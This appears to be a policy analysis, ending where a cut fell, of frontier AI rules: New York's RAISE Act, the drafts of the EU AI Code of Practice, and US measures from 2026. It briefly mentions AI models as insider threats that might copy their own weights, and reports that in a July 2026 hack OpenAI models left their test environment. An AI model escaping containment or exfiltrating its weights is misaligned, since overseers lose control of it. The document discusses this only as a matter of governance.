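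Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund the political group Leading the Future. The group released an advertisement attacking Bores, then a candidate for Congress, in the same week that Hochul proposed her rewrite. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it also donated to Hochul's reelection campaign. Dayen, the editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for the governor.

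Supporters raised money for Hochul too. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Field (2025) reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents asked the governor to sign the bill unchanged. Labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also backed it. Transformer cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers were in favor.

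Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions". Both sides donated, so the donations alone can't show whether that is true. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that Hochul's proposal would have removed key provisions that the industry opposed, which is more suggestive of industry influence. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's rewrite went further than the group had asked. Hochul may simply have found it easier to defend a text that another large state had already enacted.

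## How did the list of risks in the EU Code of Practice change between drafts?

The experts who wrote the EU Code of Practice published three drafts before the final text. In the first, in November 2024, they listed large-scale discrimination among six risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a secondary list with other threats to fundamental rights. The final text of July 2025 requires developers to consider all of these threats, but lets them set aside any that they conclude is not a systemic risk.

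### Who wrote the Code, and for what purpose

Article 55 of the AI Act creates the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not list those risks. Under Article 56, a code of practice explains how to carry out the duties in Article 55 and those in Article 53, which cover all general-purpose models, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under Article 56, the code is also expected to identify the types of systemic risk.

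A voluntary code can't settle what the Act means, though. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes a note from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the Code, and suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. The duty to assess systemic risks comes from the Act, so developers must assess large-scale discrimination if it is one, even if the Code never mentions it.

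The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them worked on safety and security, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

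The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second just five weeks later, on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first. The drafters warned readers of the second draft that where text had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". Discrimination was still on the December list, but this is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had decided to keep it.

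### The four lists

In this table, "required" means a signatory would have to assess the risk for every model with systemic risk. "Conditional" means it would have to do so only if the risk met certain tests.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
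| Cyberattack | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible source of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, except for deliberate misuse | Conditional | Must be considered, then assessed if systemic |
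| Other threats to fundamental rights, such as privacy | Could be considered | Had to be considered | Conditional | Must be considered, then assessed if systemic |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put discrimination on its main list of risks but did not require developers to consider large-scale privacy violations. The drafters were still asking how to handle AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, already complained that the list favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented threats to rights (CDT, 2024).

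The second draft partly addressed that complaint, because it would have required signatories to consider privacy, surveillance and both kinds of sexual images. But it also narrowed the discrimination category by excluding intentional misuse. The category would have covered a model that had learned a prejudice against older job applicants from its training data, but not an employer that told a model to reject them.

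The descriptions of the four surviving risks changed too. The first draft's cyberattack entry covered any help with finding or exploiting software flaws, but in December 2024 the drafters limited it to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. In March 2025 they widened the weapons entry to include accidents. Manipulation originally included disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The third draft focused on distorting people's decisions in ways that cause significant, large-scale harm, and the final text added the distortion of beliefs and mentioned democratic processes. Developers must therefore still assess some threats to rights, such as a model that could manipulate voters, under the required heading of manipulation.

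### What happened to automated AI research

The drafters first listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to unpredictable new models. In the second draft, they made it an example of losing human oversight. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists a model creating or improving other AI on its own as one of several ways humans might lose control. It also includes the ability to automate AI research in a separate list of possible sources of systemic risk.

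Suppose a model lets a company's researchers work five times as fast, while they check everything it does and can stop it at any time. Under the first draft, the company would have had to assess the faster pace as a systemic risk. Under the final text, it has to consider the model's research ability as a possible source of risk, but it could conclude that there is no loss of control and assess the matter no further. The AI Office should still learn about the model's role, because signatories must report how they use a model to develop other models and outline how they plan to develop the model itself over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

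### What "optional" meant in the third draft

Many critics described the secondary list of March 2025 as optional. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that dealing with risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quoted the drafters' use of the word "optional" and called the list "shockingly broad".

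The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used the word "optional" more narrowly, to describe risk tiers for systemic risks other than the four required ones. A tier was a measurable level of danger, such as a model being able to fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's hackers, at no more than the cost of human experts. Developers had to define tiers for each of the four required risks, including at least one tier that they considered unacceptable. If a developer selected any other systemic risk for assessment, it could skip the tiers, but it still had to analyze the risk and set some criteria for deciding whether it was acceptable.

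The Code also required signatories to select a risk beyond the four if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and if it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The critics were close to right in practice, because the drafters titled the secondary list "for potential consideration" and developers had to consult it only "as appropriate". A developer that never tested its model for discrimination might never foresee any. The drafters also described additional risks that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Signatories had to document their selection of risks for the AI Office, but a company could have met that requirement with little investigation. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the conditions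 would discourage developers from examining threats to rights.

### What a developer must do before it sets a risk aside

The final text has a stricter procedure. For each model, the developer first lists the potentially systemic risks that the model could pose. The list must be based on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Developers must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images of children. The drafters also added public mental health and concentration of power. A developer must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

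It then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk. The Code gives a systemic risk three essential characteristics:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- Its impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and their customers.

Other features, such as harm that is hard to reverse or grows with the number of users, also count toward the decision. The possible sources of risk include discriminatory bias, and the final text added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

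The developer can decide that a risk is not systemic and drop it only after this analysis. It must describe the process in its report to the AI Office, although Samwald and colleagues did not expressly require a reason for each dropped risk. If the developer finds that a risk is systemic, it must work out how the harm might happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer can't drop the four specified risks, which go through these later steps automatically.

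Compared with the first draft, the final text is weaker on discrimination, because a developer can now decide that the risk isn't systemic, but stronger on privacy, which the first draft let developers leave out altogether. The final text is stronger than the third draft on both risks.

### Does the Act require developers to assess threats to rights?

The drafters said the risks they had moved were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They pointed to the Act's rules on AI systems (products built on models) and to EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and academics, reports the reasoning behind the move, which was that threats to rights arise more clearly when someone uses a model, so the companies that build products are better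 placed to deal with them. The same model might draft advertisements for one company and rank job applicants for another, and its developer may not know about either use.

The letter's signatories replied that choices made in training and fine-tuning a model also affect these risks, and that the Act requires developers to address systemic risks even if other companies have duties about the same harm. They also rejected the defense that the draft made compliance easier by following companies' existing safety frameworks. By their count, all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.

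Much of the dispute is about Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

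The drafters relied on the opening words of the definition, calling specificity to the most advanced capabilities its "core component" in a statement published with the final text and included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Critics cited the definition's mention of fundamental rights, and CDT added that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The legislators told Virkkunen that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention".

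The mention of rights means that a violation of rights can be a systemic risk, not that every violation is one. CDT wanted developers to identify risks by the scale of their impact rather than tie them strictly to new capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the words "specific to". But those words don't justify assuming in advance that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. CDT cited research on African American English which found that larger language models could understand the dialect better and still be more prejudiced against its speakers. One line of research can't settle the matter, but it is a good reason to make developers check, as the final text does.

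CDT also found gaps in the other laws. The platform law's duty to assess risks covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess threats to rights. How data protection law applies to a model depends on the case. The EU has also postponed most of the Act's own rules on high-risk systems, so some of the protection the drafters were counting on has not yet taken effect.

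In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected to the four required risks themselves and warned that having to assess them would shut out smaller developers and researchers. That seems unlikely while the requirement covers few companies, and the drafters had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15. The objection would carry more weight if hundreds of models passed the Act's compute threshold, which the drafters warned in July 2025 might happen within a few years unless the Commission updated the threshold.

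### A hiring model under the first and final texts

Suppose 500 European companies screen job applicants with software built on the same frontier model. The software recommends interviews for 25% of applicants with familiar names but only 20% of equally qualified applicants with foreign-sounding names. A company with 40 applicants in the second group would interview 8 of them instead of 10, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Across all 500 companies, 1,000 of 20,000 such applicants would lose an interview.

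This is a difficult case for the argument that product makers should handle such harms. The model's developer could find the pattern by running thousands of matched applications that differ only in the name, while each employer sees too few applicants to notice it. CDT argued that the Act's risk management rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, would miss a bias that came from the underlying model, because redesigning the product wouldn't change the model. But a software company could remove names before the model reads the applications, which would reduce this bias.

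The first draft would have required the developer to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. The developer would have had to analyze how its model could lead to such discrimination and how likely that was, collect evidence, and sort the model's bias into tiers of severity, with at least one tier that was intolerable without safeguards.

Under the final text, the developer has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks, then decide whether the risk is systemic. The bias can clearly spread through the companies that use the model, but it is less clear whether 1,000 lost interviews amount to a significant impact on the EU market. The developer's best argument for dropping the risk is that much weaker software can also screen applicants unfairly, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The AI Office could reply that 500 companies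 trust the model with this work only because it reads applications about as well as a recruiter, and that a weaker model would not have affected so many people.

If the developer's argument succeeds, the developer only has to describe its process in its report. If the argument fails, the developer has to test the model for bias and may release it only after finding the risk acceptable. But neither text limits how much bias is acceptable, so the developer would choose the standard.

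## How did the EU Code's duties on outside evaluation and publication change?

Because developers have an interest in the results of their own tests, the Code's drafters wanted outsiders to test models before release and companies to publish the results. Over four versions, the drafters turned a vague request for outside testing into a general rule with two exceptions. But they weakened the duty to publish from whole reports to summaries, which a company must release only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

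| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for some risks | For "all systemic risks identified", with exceptions, from November 2025 | For each systemic risk, with exceptions and no later start date |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Frameworks, and model reports "or similar documents" | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
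| Performance indicators | Planned | Examples, some with numerical targets | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | "Appropriate" protections | Protections in the EU's whistleblower directive, at companies with more than 50 employees | No retaliation against any worker | No retaliation, as an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Security of unreleased weights | In proportion to the risk | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 "or equivalent" | The developer's own goal, with a minimum |
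| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |

RAND SL3 is the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. A company at this level should be able to stop well-resourced criminals and malicious insiders, but not the most capable state hackers.

### How outside evaluation became the rule

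The European Commission's first draft did not specify how much outside testing was enough or who counted as an expert. The drafters asked readers how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

The European Commission's second draft required a developer to use outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess it. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain this in its Model Report, the safety report it sends to the AI Office for each model.

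In March 2025, the European Commission's third draft required developers to get an outside assessment of every systemic risk they had identified, unless the new model was a safe derivative of an existing one or was similarly safe. The draft gave developers until 2 November 2025 to find assessors, but the final text dropped this delay.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also reduced the role of outside evaluators. The third draft had called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations. Outside evaluators may test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin and whether its safeguards hold. The developer can then estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm without involving them.

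The final text is much more precise than the first draft about evaluators' working conditions. Evaluators should get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission. Evaluators must also not depend financially on the developer, so a firm that earns half its income from one developer would struggle to qualify.

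The first draft also called for "meaningful independent testing" after release. The final text requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access at that stage, including access to a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The second draft had suggested 60 days and the third 30.

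### When a developer may rely on its own tests

The first exception covers a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called a safe reference model. The developer goes through four steps for each systemic risk:

1. It finds a reference model. This model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
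2. It checks that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
3. It compares scores on relevant benchmarks. The new model must score no higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
4. It looks for any other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

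The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" is too strong, because a reference model from before July 2025 did not have to go through the Code's assessment.

Suppose a developer released a model in May 2025 and now wants to release a cheaper one. The old model scored 42% on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and the new one scores 41%. On tests of hacking, the old model scored 45% and the new one scores 60%. If the new model also passes the other steps, the developer may rely on its own tests for biological weapons. The developer needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks, because the hacking score has risen well beyond any margin of error.

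The second exception applies if the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. For example, if the only two qualified firms are fully booked, the developer may release the model based on its own hacking tests. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. A developer that started looking a week before release could not use this exception. With four weeks for the call and four for testing, a careful company would start at least two months ahead.

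An evaluator that needs confidential information but won't agree to protect it does not count as qualified. This rule is reasonable, but a developer can use it to exclude evaluators by insisting on very strict confidentiality terms.

The exception for similar models is more worrying because a new model that completes the Code's process can become the reference for the next. Capabilities could therefore increase through a series of small gains without an outside evaluation. The safety margin should limit this, and the AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, which has to be in the Model Report. A developer that judges its model to be similar is also excused from giving outsiders access after release and from publishing a summary of the Model Report.

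### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

In the second draft, the drafters let companies publish system cards, which many already released with new models, instead of their Model Reports. They also presented letting companies remove sensitive commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had allowed it in almost the same words. The bigger change came in the third draft, whose commitments, as listed by the European Commission, limited publication to information needed "to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks".

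The final text keeps a similar condition, and the developer judges first whether it applies. Publication lets independent researchers look for mistakes in the tests, which they can't do if only the AI Office has the full report. A company might still argue that giving the report to the Office makes publication unnecessary.

The loss matters less for the largest American developers because California's SB 53 requires them, without this condition, to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It matters more for a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

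The AI Office gets more detail than the public. A Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of how the developer ran each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

But the AI Office may get the report later than the drafters first intended. The first draft would have required companies to send reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to". The second and third drafts moved the deadline to the day of release. The final text lets a developer take another 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include the test results or the outside evaluators' reports,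 so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence about its safety.

The third draft also dropped all performance indicators, which would have made companies easier to compare, in favor of "sharpened" reporting commitments. Indicators in the second draft included the percentage of copies of a model's weights that had the required security, with a target of 100%, and whether outside researchers got access within 30 days of a formal request. Some readers thought such indicators were compulsory, which the drafters said they had not intended. The final measures still include a few numbers, such as a deadline of five business days to give the AI Office an updated framework.

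Under the first draft of the Code, developers would review each year whether they had followed their own frameworks. After companies complained about paperwork, the third draft dropped this separate review, though developers still had to cover the question in updated Model Reports. The final text restored a yearly review that records each breach and the reasons for it. Developers can do this review themselves, unlike the yearly audit in Illinois, and the Code doesn't require them to send it to the AI Office.

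### Weights, incidents and whistleblowers

The drafters dropped the RAND SL3 benchmark and let developers set their own security goals, but they kept most of the threat that SL3 was based on. Every goal must cover insiders and, at minimum, outside attackers equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure already in place. This closely follows RAND's own description of the attackers that SL3 should stop.

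The final text weakened outside checks on security more clearly. The second draft called for "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party". The final text calls for outside reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". But its measures on insiders are broader than the second draft's, which covered employees and contractors. The final text also counts AI models as possible insiders and says developers should isolate them so they can't copy their own weights elsewhere.

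Incident reporting became stricter overall. The final deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

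The developer must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks. It must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was involved. The third draft had also set a ten-day limit for "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", but the final text applies that limit only to deaths, so a developer has 15 days to report a life-threatening injury. The first draft also required developers to report near misses. The second only encouraged them to do so, and the final text asks for information about near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

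The Code still covers events that California's law does not. A signatory has five days to tell the AI Office about a theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

The Code also appears to cover the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. OpenAI is a signatory, the reporting duty applies throughout a model's development, and the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI would have had five days to report the break-in after connecting it to its own models. It could object that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence over the Code, requires a worse outcome, such as a death or serious harm to property. But if that objection always succeeded, the Code's five-day category would mean little, because many thefts of model weights would not meet the Act's definition either.

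The final Code weakened protection for whistleblowers. The third draft would have committed companies of any size not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final text describes retaliation more fully, mentioning dismissal, legal action and negative evaluations, but lists avoiding it only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The EU's whistleblower directive still protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer who reports a dangerous model without suspecting a breach may have to rely on the Code's weaker wording.

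### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

AI companies objected that publishing Model Reports went further than the Act required. They also told the drafters that compulsory outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, that there were too few assessors, and that the requirement might in effect become a system of approval before release.

They had a point about the text, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or publication. The drafters based the duty of outside assessment on Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, which refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. This wording allows a rule on outside testing, but it less clearly requires one.

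The drafters' best reply is that the Code is optional. In their statement on the final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they call it "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties, so a developer with a better method can use that instead. A guide to compliance also has to be more specific than the law to add anything to it. These arguments defend outside testing better than publication, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and an independent test can make an evaluation more reliable. Publishing the results is a separate step, so the drafters' retreat on publication is easier to justify as a reading of the law.

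The fear of an approval system had some basis in the first draft, where the drafters asked developers to say when their decisions would "require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. In the second draft, the drafters clarified that developers did not need such authorisation and could disagree with their assessors. The shortage of assessors is a weak reason to make outside testing entirely voluntary, since the final text exempts a developer that looks for an assessor in time but can't find one.

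Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, defended the broader idea of checking models themselves. Responding to the third draft, Marcus compared a model to a car engine, which regulators check for safety once instead of certifying every vehicle that uses it. The comparison supports strict tests of the model but doesn't settle who should run them.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

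Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI are among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all the duties on outside evaluation, weights and incidents. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that even the final Code went far beyond the Act.

For the first year, until August 2026, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the Code. Since then it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

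The Act gives the Commission other powers that California lacks. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with help from outside experts and access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can use these powers to enforce the Act, but not the Code itself. If a signatory skips an outside evaluation without qualifying for an exception, the Commission can't fine the company for that alone. It would have to show that the company had failed to evaluate its model or reduce systemic risks as Article 55 requires. But the company would have lost its simplest evidence of compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

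By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months. Its small evaluation unit will struggle to check every developer's claim that a new model is similar to an old one, so outside evaluators' reports matter for enforcement as well as safety.

The "digital omnibus", the 2026 amendments that delayed most rules on high-risk systems, did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the start of fines. A separate grace period in the original Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under the Code, some of those models can already serve as safe reference models, so a developer may use one to avoid an outside evaluation of another model before the older one has to meet the Act's requirements.

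## Would Washington's 2026 measures restore the dropped duties or remove those that remain?

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 restored none of the reporting duties he had revoked in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced seven weeks later, would require audits nationwide and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. But it would also stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing most of their own frontier AI laws. In October, a leaked draft showed that Anthropic was proposing a weaker federal law.

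### A voluntary review focused on hacking

Executive Order 14409 lets companies offer the government early access to a "covered frontier model". According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

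A participating company gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators. The order sets no minimum, so two days would fit its wording.

Trump had canceled a stricter version in late May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. A source told Axios that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, had secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

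Sacks also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't use that section to create a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. By July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

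| Subject | Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | Executive Order 14409, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Planned training runs | Companies had to report them | No duty |
| Model weights | Companies had to report who held them and how they protected them | No duty |
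| Dangerous capabilities | Companies had to report results of their own tests, including on biological weapons | Companies may let the government examine the model |
| Large computing clusters | Companies had to report location and power | No duty |
| Foreign cloud customers | Draft rule only | No duty |
| Stopping a release | No power | No power |

The government may regain some of the lost information through voluntary disclosure. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face probing questions about their training data and red-team results. *"We hope to sign the agreement soon"* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same.

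The public knows little about the terms of the administration's voluntary framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalized it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

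At the end of September, Trump and six companies agreed on a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised independent audits and strong internal controls. The accord also covers board oversight and is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Independent audits, which legislators had cut from the California and New York bills, therefore returned as a promise the federal government cannot enforce.

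### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance. The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers. The dollar amounts in the table are totals for the past three years, and a developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier.

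| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

These tiers would not cover the same companies as California's $500 million revenue test. A company with $20 million in annual revenue that had spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years would need one only under SB 53. A company with no revenue would stay in the lowest federal tier no matter how much it spent.

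The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute and dollar thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. This restriction is strange because the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

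The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the commitments in safety frameworks. SB 53 sets no such minimums. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration that disliked regulation could set the minimums very low.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Under one of the FRONTIER Act's two outside checks, every large developer would hire an auditor each year to assess whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The audit closely resembles the one Illinois requires from 2028. The auditor would need experience with experts in frontier model safety, but not a license.

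Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use, and would report at least every six months. No American law requires this now, and it goes beyond the audit that California legislators deleted from SB 53, which would have checked only whether a company kept its promises.

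The verifier's standard is fairly loose, because a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer passes easily. The bill doesn't address the possibility that the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits while other people bear the risk.

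A bad assessment would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the Under Secretary would receive the opinion. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the recommended changes.

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which would tempt the verifier to be lenient, as it does auditors. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had recommended adequate corrections and the developer had ignored them. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that caused death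 or serious injury.

### Incident reports and fines

The FRONTIER Act would restore most of the incident reporting duties that California cut. A developer would have 72 hours to report any theft of model weights or any loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. As in SB 1047, the 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, since OpenAI's models had left their test environment.

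That hack also led to calls for a stronger bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for language on containing models and for a committee vote on amendments in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million, the same as in SB 53, but each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that published its audit report 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. The fines would also apply to the smallest tier of developers, whereas SB 53's apply only to large developers. Both the federal government and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

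The FRONTIER Act's rules on false statements are narrower than SB 53's, which cover any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Act's ban for all frontier developers covers only statements in their reports on new models that they know to be inaccurate or misleading. The Act also penalizes large developers for false information in their registration statements, and very large developers for material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they send the government after each assessment.

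The bill also leaves out several duties in Biden's order. Developers would not have to report planned training runs or large computing clusters, so the government might first hear of a new model when its developer released it.

### The power to suspend a model

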